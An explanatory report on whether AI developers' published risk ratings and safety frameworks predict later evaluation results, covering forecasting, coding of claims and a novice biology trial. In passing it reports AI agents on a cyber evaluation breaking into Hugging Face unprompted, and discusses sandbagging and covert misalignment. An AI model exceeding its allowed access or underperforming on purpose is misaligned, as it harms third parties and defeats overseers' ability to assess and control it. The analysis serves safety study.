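# Do AI developers' risk ratings predict later evaluation results?

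## Risk tiers and the evaluations that follow them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish ratings of how dangerous those models are. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may rate a model "High" or "Critical" for a danger such as cyberattack. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, may describe a risk as "low". Google DeepMind reports whether a model has reached a "critical capability level". Each rating is a judgement based on the evidence the company had at the time, and later tests, outside reviews and accidents can help show whether it was right.

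In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated AI research as low for the models it had on 15 July. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this rating after seeing a private version of the report and a good deal of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for this danger.

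According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors five days later, in a filing of 10 November, that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. It based this on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, so the filing does not settle whether METR was right about July. METR's review is a second judgement by well-informed outsiders, which is weaker evidence than a test result or an accident. One rating and one review are also too few to show whether such ratings predict later results. That would take many ratings and a clear idea of what each one means.

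### How three safety frameworks grade danger

A safety framework defines what a developer's risk ratings mean. It is a published policy in which the developer names dangerous capabilities and states what it will do when a model reaches them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. If a framework has several ordered levels, each one is a tier.

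The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, for each of three risk categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to laboratory equipment, completes the engineering of a threat with no human involved. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI formerly had a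 Medium tier too, where it placed o1-preview and o1-mini for biological risk, so a record that includes those models mixes two scales.

Anthropic grades risk differently. Until February 2026, its policy tied each threshold to an AI Safety Level, a numbered set of protections such as ASL-3. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds but no numbered levels. At each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that the danger remains under control, but Anthropic leaves largely open which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed it. Two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model at CB-2 can do the work of a world-leading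 specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, especially inside AI companies.

The threshold in the November filing is the one for automated research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects double the former rate of progress and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of a model by 9. At double the rate, the yearly factor is 81, equal to two normal years of progress. Because an expected doubling also counts,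 Anthropic could declare the threshold met on 10 November even though, as Zinner points out, it had written one day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it.

On the day of its review, METR also published an estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's threshold sounds similar but uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the work. AI may already have contributed somewhat to last year's pace.

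Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on critical capability levels, the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path without safeguards. In version 3.0, as quoted by METR, a model at the first such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) reports that version 3.1, of April 2026, has Tracked Capability Levels alongside the critical ones. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

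The labels are not equivalent across companies. Google DeepMind's first "critical" level for weapons seems closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help with weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world where the best models are those of 2023.

### Who makes the rating, and from what evidence

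All three companies rate their own models. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, top management approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint board members, the right to request outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer.

Much of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations. Testers cannot have a model help build a real weapon, so they score it on tasks that stand in for parts of the work. For example, Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which measure how much better novices do with the model's help. Anthropic also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and tested it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

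A model may score poorly because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI plans either to find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

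Evaluation scores still have to be interpreted before a model is assigned to a risk tier. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in preparation. After further testing, OpenAI believed by 1 September, the date of its *Path to Astra*, that the model met the Critical threshold.

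Developers publish their risk ratings mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its behaviour, test results and safeguards. A risk report covers a company's models as of a given date, including those that only its staff use, and gives an overall level of risk based on a description of each danger. Both can have gaps, as can outside reviews that depend on a developer's data. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November analysis of the company's research pace, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded, in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, that the redactions make the work harder for others to check.

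### Capability and the risk that remains

Capability is what a model can do without restrictions. Residual risk is the danger that remains after safeguards, and it depends on the model, who has access to it, how hard they try to misuse it, and how often the safeguards fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use, from sealed-off computing environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

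If a model could guide a novice to a known pathogen but a filter blocks nearly every such request, the residual risk may be small. The filter leaves the model's capability unchanged, so a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) gets that capability without the filter.

A model can therefore have both a high tier and a low residual risk, and a later result may bear on only one of them. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, with a Critical rating and only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. If outsiders confirm the figure, it would support the tier, but it would not measure how much harm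 the product will do when those customers use it.

Residual-risk ratings are also harder to check because they depend on a long argument. In its August report, Anthropic makes a series of graded claims about misalignment (AI systems with aims their makers did not intend). It judges that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from the misalignment it already knows of is "low". It considers severe, pervasive misalignment that has escaped notice "very unlikely", and if such misalignment does exist, it considers mitigation of the harm "somewhat likely". A new finding that refuted one of these claims might or might not change the overall rating, depending on how well the other claims support it.

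### Discrimination, calibration and base rate

A forecast can be good in two separate ways, as an example about rain shows. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. The base rate of rain is then 30 per cent. A base rate is how often an event occurs across all comparable cases, regardless of what was forecast for each one. Ana forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning. Ben forecasts 20 per cent on the days that turn out wet and 10 per cent on the days that stay dry.

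| Forecaster | Chance given on the 3 wet days | Chance given on the 7 dry days | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | perfect | none |
| Ben | 20% | 10% | poor | perfect |

Calibration is agreement between stated likelihoods and how often the events occur. Ana's forecasts are calibrated, since it rained on three of the ten days when she gave a 30 per cent chance. Discrimination is the degree to which higher forecasts go with the event. Ana's forecasts show none, because they are the same for wet days as for dry ones. Ben's forecasts separate wet days from dry ones without error, but they are badly calibrated, because it rained every time he gave a 20 per cent chance. A listener who had studied Ben's record would know which days to carry an umbrella, but one who took his numbers at face value might leave it at home all week.

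Risk tiers such as High and Critical are ranked but don't give probabilities. Later tests can therefore measure their discrimination, meaning whether models in higher tiers show greater capabilities, but not their calibration. The base rate matters most for rare events. A company that rates the risk of catastrophe as low for every model will probably see no catastrophe after most of those ratings, whether or not it can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

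### What depends on the ratings, and who has checked them

Risk ratings affect how developers use their resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after judging that Astra might be Critical, the company required its strictest security for all work with Astra models, extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and kept a significant number of workloads on hold until they could meet the new standard. It estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored. OpenAI also announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Rating a model too high wastes some of these resources and delays useful research, while a rating that is too low leaves a dangerous model with weak protection.

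The law has also begun to rely on the frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

No published study appears to have scored a full set of these ratings against later results. The nearest work, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), instead graded twelve framework documents on 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will accept, and thresholds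 often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition behind them. This makes the ratings hard to test, because it is unclear what would show one to be wrong.

The earlier studies that Stelling and colleagues review either describe what frameworks contain or judge whether the contents are adequate. Samadi offers a method for scoring how well a public document supports its safety claims, but explicitly does not assess whether the model is safe. A company could judge its models well or badly regardless of the quality of its document.

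## What a developer's risk statement claims

Checking a risk statement against later results requires knowing which results would show it to be wrong, and these differ even between statements that sound alike. A developer that says a model is below a threshold is more likely to be wrong than one that says only that the model might be above it.

### Four kinds of statement

A status determination is a statement of whether a model currently meets a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026 for a new programming model, ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement. One good demonstration that the same model, with the tools available at the time, could match a strong mid-career research engineer could refute this. A claim that a model does meet a threshold is harder to refute, because outsiders who fail to reproduce the ability may have tested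 for it badly. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

In a precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as having reached a tier because it cannot rule out that the model has. OpenAI's August statement about Astra and the Critical tier was precautionary, and OpenAI replaced it with a status determination in September. If the extra tests had instead shown that Astra fell short of Critical, the August statement would still have been true, because it described the evidence OpenAI had in August. It would have been wrong only if that evidence had already shown that Astra was safely below Critical.

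A threshold forecast is a statement that a future model will, or may, reach a capability threshold. In the December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI said it expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". A forecast that a model will cross a threshold is wrong if none has done so by the deadline. If the forecast has no deadline, or says only that a model "may" cross, no result can prove it wrong.

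A residual-risk rating is a graded judgement of the danger left after safeguards, such as Anthropic's "low" for automated research. A single event can't show whether the rating was right, because a catastrophe can follow a justified rating of low risk, and a year without one is likely even if the rating was too low. Critics usually have to challenge the argument behind the rating, for example by showing that a filter blocks fewer dangerous requests than the developer believed.

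### What a statement needs before anyone can score it

Scoring a risk statement requires a defined event, a date, a source that settles whether the event happened, and a probability. The probability is needed to test calibration but not discrimination. OpenAI's wording usually includes one or two of these four elements.

| Statement | Event | Date | Source that settles it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
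| GPT-5.3-Codex does not reach High in AI self-improvement | Matching a mid-career research engineer | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's own judgement | None (stated as fact) |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | Either of two defined attack abilities | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's own judgement | Somewhere above zero |
| Models will cross the High cyber threshold soon | A crossing, without saying whose models | "In the near future" | OpenAI's own judgement | "Expect" |
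| Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Harm on the scale the framework defines | No period given | None | None |

A scorable version of the forecast might give a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI will determine by 30 June 2026 that one of its own models meets the High threshold for cybersecurity, not counting precautionary classifications. Without that exclusion, people could disagree about whether a precautionary classification meant the forecast had come true.

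A serious gap is that no independent source settles whether a developer's risk statement was right. Under its framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, but its Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence and can ask for deeper study first. OpenAI therefore decides whether its own statement was right. Outsiders can disagree, but they have no agreed way to overturn the decision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. Two weeks later, OpenAI still rated its earlier models High rather than Critical.

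The definition of the event can also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, so a record has to note which version each statement relied on.

The frameworks also lack probabilities. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and early 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None provided for estimating probabilities or stated how much residual risk the company would accept. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence. Many developers would reject that view, but the criticism about missing numbers doesn't depend on it. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance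 of catastrophic failure, and they argue that even a guess is better than nothing if the company updates it. A developer might reply that a guessed number looks more precise than it is, which is a reason to publish a range.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the difference between treating a model as High and finding that it is. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents in which attackers had done severe harm in these ways and concluded that every one had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or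 escape notice. It chose a test for each skill and, for each test, set a "canary" threshold, a score that would serve as a warning.

On professional capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, it scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87. The clear improvement was on Cyber Range, where a model attacks a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts.

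No earlier model had passed all three canary thresholds. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests leave out much of what real attackers face, such as active defenders and cluttered networks. The results meant that OpenAI could no longer rule out High, but they did not show that the model had reached it.

GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, the skill that OpenAI pairs with CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 challenges from that benchmark three times each. If the CVE-Bench result kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, it trailed the newer model, which OpenAI treated as High, by only about three successes in 102 attempts.

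Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found less improvement. The model succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, but GPT-5.2 Thinking had reached 100 per cent with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than both earlier models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack.

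OpenAI's claim in the system card fits this mixed evidence. The company said that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High and was taking a precautionary approach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, posting that this was the first OpenAI model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). Someone who relied on his post would record that the model had reached High, when the system card said only that OpenAI was treating it as High as a precaution. A later test that put the model below High would refute Altman's claim but not the one in the system card.

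The label also left unclear which safeguards OpenAI had to apply. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing the model without the protections against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The framework lists those protections among the requirements for High cyber capability when a model is in large-scale internal use. However, it describes the danger they address in terms of models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

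The problem goes beyond OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks and found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. Inferring a company's beliefs from its actions is therefore risky. A company that continues after a warning may think the danger is small, or its framework may let it continue whatever it believes.

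### When a precaution is worth its cost

OpenAI could be right to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High even if the model probably was not. Suppose that p is the probability that a model is above the threshold. C is the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L is the loss from a miss, where a model above the threshold goes without them. Applying the safeguards wastes C if the model is below the threshold, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Leaving them off costs L if the model is above the threshold, so the expected loss is pL. Applying them is better when

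(1 − p)C < pL

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + L), and dividing by C + L gives the rule:

apply the safeguards when p > C/(C + L)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as needless safeguards, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. Suppose a developer has 100 models, each with a 10 per cent chance of being above the threshold. If it protects them all, it will waste safeguards on about 90 of them, an expected loss of 90C. If it protects none, it can expect 10 misses, a loss of 190C. It should therefore protect them all, even though about nine in ten will turn out to be below the threshold. Counting those precautionary classifications as errors would treat each one as a claim that the model was above the threshold, which the developer never made.

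The cut-off depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the loss, the benefit of applying them falls from 19C to 9.5C and the cut-off rises to about 9.5 per cent. Safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that the checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a value for p, C or L for either model, so a reader can't tell whether "cannot rule out" means a 6 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance, or whether OpenAI uses a rule like this at all. A long record could eventually show that a developer was too cautious. If every model it classified had at least a 5 per cent chance of being above the threshold, and the cases were independent, the chance that the first 60 would all prove to be below it would be at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Sixty such results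 in a row would therefore be good evidence that the developer's classifications were too cautious for a 5 per cent cut-off, but a handful would show very little.

### Turning words into numbers

Most risk statements express likelihood in words, and a scorer has to decide what the words mean. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, faced this problem in 1951, when his office reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours. Kent took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65 per cent, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on it, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed fixed probability ranges for a short list of phrases.

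Two later scales are in official use, one in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standard for American intelligence analysis, and one that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses in its scientific assessments. The table gives the ranges from the 2015 version of the directive and the IPCC's 2010 guidance.

| Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
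| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| (no phrase) | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

An American intelligence analyst who writes "unlikely" means at least a 20 per cent chance, but a climate scientist may use the word for an event with almost no chance, because the IPCC's ranges overlap by design and an exceptionally unlikely event is also unlikely. These definitions don't show how accurate the judgements on either scale have been.

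When a risk statement gives no scale for words like "unlikely", readers decide for themselves what probability the words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises the evidence. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement between populations on most of them. The exception was "possible", which some people took to mean a chance near zero and others near 50 per cent. People are also less precise when they put a number on negative words like "unlikely" than on positive words like "likely", and on average the two numbers add up to about 85 per cent instead of 100. Reassuring risk statements tend to use negative words, so their meaning is less certain than that of statements with positive words.

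Using a language model to convert a developer's words into numbers would not remove the problem. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign numbers to eleven expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers. For "possible", the models' average was about 51 per cent and the human average about 37 per cent. A model's conversion might therefore make a developer look more worried than it was.

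Some evidence favours letting experts use words. Zimmer (1985), in *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty*, asked 24 bank clerks to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the Deutschmark four weeks ahead. Half answered in words, as they would to a client, and half gave a percentage change. When Zimmer converted the verbal answers into numbers, they were more accurate and more consistent than the percentages. The clerks who used words also considered factors like political stability, while the others kept to factors usually expressed in figures. With twelve clerks in each group this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer should reason in words and then add a range.

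Zimmer also found that the same word meant different things to different people, and he modelled each word as a range without sharp boundaries. A scorer should use ranges too. If developers call 40 events "very unlikely" and 6 of them happen, the rate is 15 per cent. That is within ICD 203's range for the phrase, 5 to 20 per cent, but above the IPCC's limit of 10 per cent. If the scorer picked a single value, such as 5 per cent, that choice would make the developers look overconfident. If a developer has defined its words, the scorer should use that definition. Otherwise, the scorer should take a range wide enough to cover the plausible readings, repeat the calculation at both ends, and treat the verdict as undecided if it changes.

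Even a good range may be too wide for catastrophes. The lowest category on the IPCC scale covers probabilities from zero to 1 per cent, but a 1 per cent chance of an event that kills thousands of people would alarm regulators. Likelihood scales also do not apply to a "low" risk, because risk combines likelihood with severity. A low risk might be a moderate chance of a small harm or a tiny chance of a vast one.

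### Sorting the statements without knowing the outcomes

Someone who knows the outcome will be tempted to read a vague statement in a way that makes it right or wrong. A study should therefore have two coders classify the statements independently, without seeing the outcomes. A third person would first collect the passages, divide them into single claims, and replace the names of models and companies with placeholders. The passages need dividing because developers put several claims together. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, OpenAI followed a status determination on cybersecurity directly with a threshold forecast.

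The coders would then follow written rules, which might include preferring the system card to an executive's post. They would also use the original wording, because developers' later descriptions change. For example, OpenAI wrote in February that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but by August it was describing its earlier models as "assessed at" High. For each claim, a coder would choose one of the four kinds and record the event, the date, the source that would settle it and the range of probabilities, leaving blank whatever the developer left out. Hiding the outcomes from coders will never work perfectly, since anyone who follows AI would recognise Astra under a code name, but coders from another field might be less likely to recognise the models.

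Suppose the two coders classify 100 claims as follows.

| | B: status | B: precautionary | B: forecast | B: residual risk | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: status | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A: precautionary | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A: forecast | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| A: residual risk | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total for B | 45 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on the 83 claims along the diagonal, but they would have agreed on some of these by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If the coders had assigned labels at random in these same proportions, both would have chosen "status" for 0.50 × 0.45, or 22.5 per cent, of the claims. Doing the same for the other kinds and adding up the results gives a chance agreement of 32.5 per cent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

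κ = (0.83 − 0.325)/(1 − 0.325) ≈ 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The overall kappa of 0.75 is "substantial" by a common rule of thumb, but agreement was weaker on precautionary claims. The coders agreed on only 15 of the 30 claims that at least one of them called precautionary, and kappa for "precautionary" against everything else is 0.57. The study would need a better rule for telling "is High" from "treated as High" before it could measure how often either kind of statement proves right.

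Kappa can also mislead when one kind of statement dominates. If two coders each label 95 of 100 claims as status determinations and agree on 92 overall, kappa is only about 0.16, because they would agree on about 90 by chance. A study should therefore publish the whole table of the coders' labels alongside kappa. They should also settle their disagreements and fix the final labels before they learn what the models went on to do.

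## What counts as a later result

After sorting a developer's statements, a scorer has to decide which later results to check them against. The earliest results tend to measure something narrower than the danger the developer described. The most direct evidence would be a real attack, which may never happen.

### Capability, propensity, uplift and harm

Later results can measure a model's capability or its propensity, meaning what it does without being asked. They can also measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with other tools, or the resulting harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed both capability and propensity, since nobody had asked them to attack another company.

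People don't always get the full benefit of a capable model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them.

An outcome has construct match if it measures what the statement was about. For example, AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. The published study of it can't test a claim that a model is High in biology, because OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives to novices. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that the study does not show that novices can do dangerous biological work, or measure how much help they would get. AutoDNA is more relevant to the Critical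 tier, which a model can reach by engineering a threat through laboratory equipment with no human involved. But it falls well short of that tier, because people built the laboratory, prepared its reagents and dealt with some of its breakdowns.

### From a repeat test to an incident

The quickest check is usually the developer's own repeat test. OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and 25 days later it believed that the model did. A repeat test can show that a rating was too low, if testers get better performance from the same model, or that an earlier score was inflated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an example of inflation. The company had reported 43 per cent for o3, an earlier model, on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but lowered the figure after further work to exclude answers the model could have found online. However,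 the same company designs the tests, runs them and interprets the scores, so if it is wrong about what makes a model dangerous, repeating the test will not reveal the mistake.

An independent evaluation partly removes that weakness. It can happen before release if the developer grants early access, or months later if it doesn't. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had early access to ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and runs code for its user. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while the older o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favoured the newer model. On two other sets of questions the agent did worse than o3, apparently because the product had changed during testing and begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. An evaluation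 like this can refute a claim that a model lacks an ability, but it can't show what a novice would achieve with the model's help.

Measuring uplift requires human participants. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use only older tools, then compare how the two groups do. The results can support or undermine a claim about how much the model helps novices. However, a trial takes months, during which developers release new models, and no responsible researcher would ask participants to make a real weapon.

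Misuse and accidents can happen at any time. Business Today, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, described ChatGPT users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests, but some users received step-by-step answers that a person with high-school biology could follow, and OpenAI suspended their accounts. This is evidence about the safeguards, and therefore about residual risk, but it doesn't show that anyone could have made a weapon from the answers. A successful attack would be stronger evidence, although investigators would still have to work out whether the attacker needed the model.

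### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's framework defines that threshold as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", beyond the tools available in 2021, that enables "novice" actors to create known threats. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". In the system card, OpenAI paraphrases the threshold as meaningful help for a novice "to create severe biological harm". This is stricter, because someone could create a known threat without hurting anyone.

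OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold, but its previous models had already been close, and it believed that a series of small improvements could be enough for a model to reach it.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but it scored below the PhD scientists' median of 42 per cent. On multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print, it scored higher than about 80 per cent of PhD-level experts but lower than the experts' consensus answers. OpenAI also had seven biosecurity specialists each spend three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They saw substantial benefits for graduate students with laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate would still lack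 practical skills and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced user by months. They worried most about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

### A trial with 153 novices

When OpenAI launched the product, a randomised trial of AI help for novices was already under way in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. About half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no science teaching. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and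 the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests, so the trial is suitable for testing capability tiers but not for checking a residual-risk rating.

The tasks stood in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial started: completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times.

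Other measures were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, which was significant. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Because so few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis after the trial that pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (That both intervals end at 2.62 is a coincidence.)

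Participants in the AI group thought the models were less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, and both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

### Why the trial leaves the rating open

The trial does not prove that OpenAI was too cautious. The rating was a precaution, so it should be judged by whether OpenAI could rule out High in July 2025, when the trial was still running. The specialists' worry about a persistent novice suggests that it could not.

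The trial is also an imperfect test of the stronger claim, which OpenAI did not make, that its model had reached High.

| | OpenAI's High threshold | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with at most two weeks of laboratory experience |
| What they do | Create a known threat | Complete separate tasks with harmless materials |
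| Compared with | Tools of 2021 | The internet of 2025, with AI blocked |
| How much help counts | "Meaningful" | A statistically significant increase in completion |

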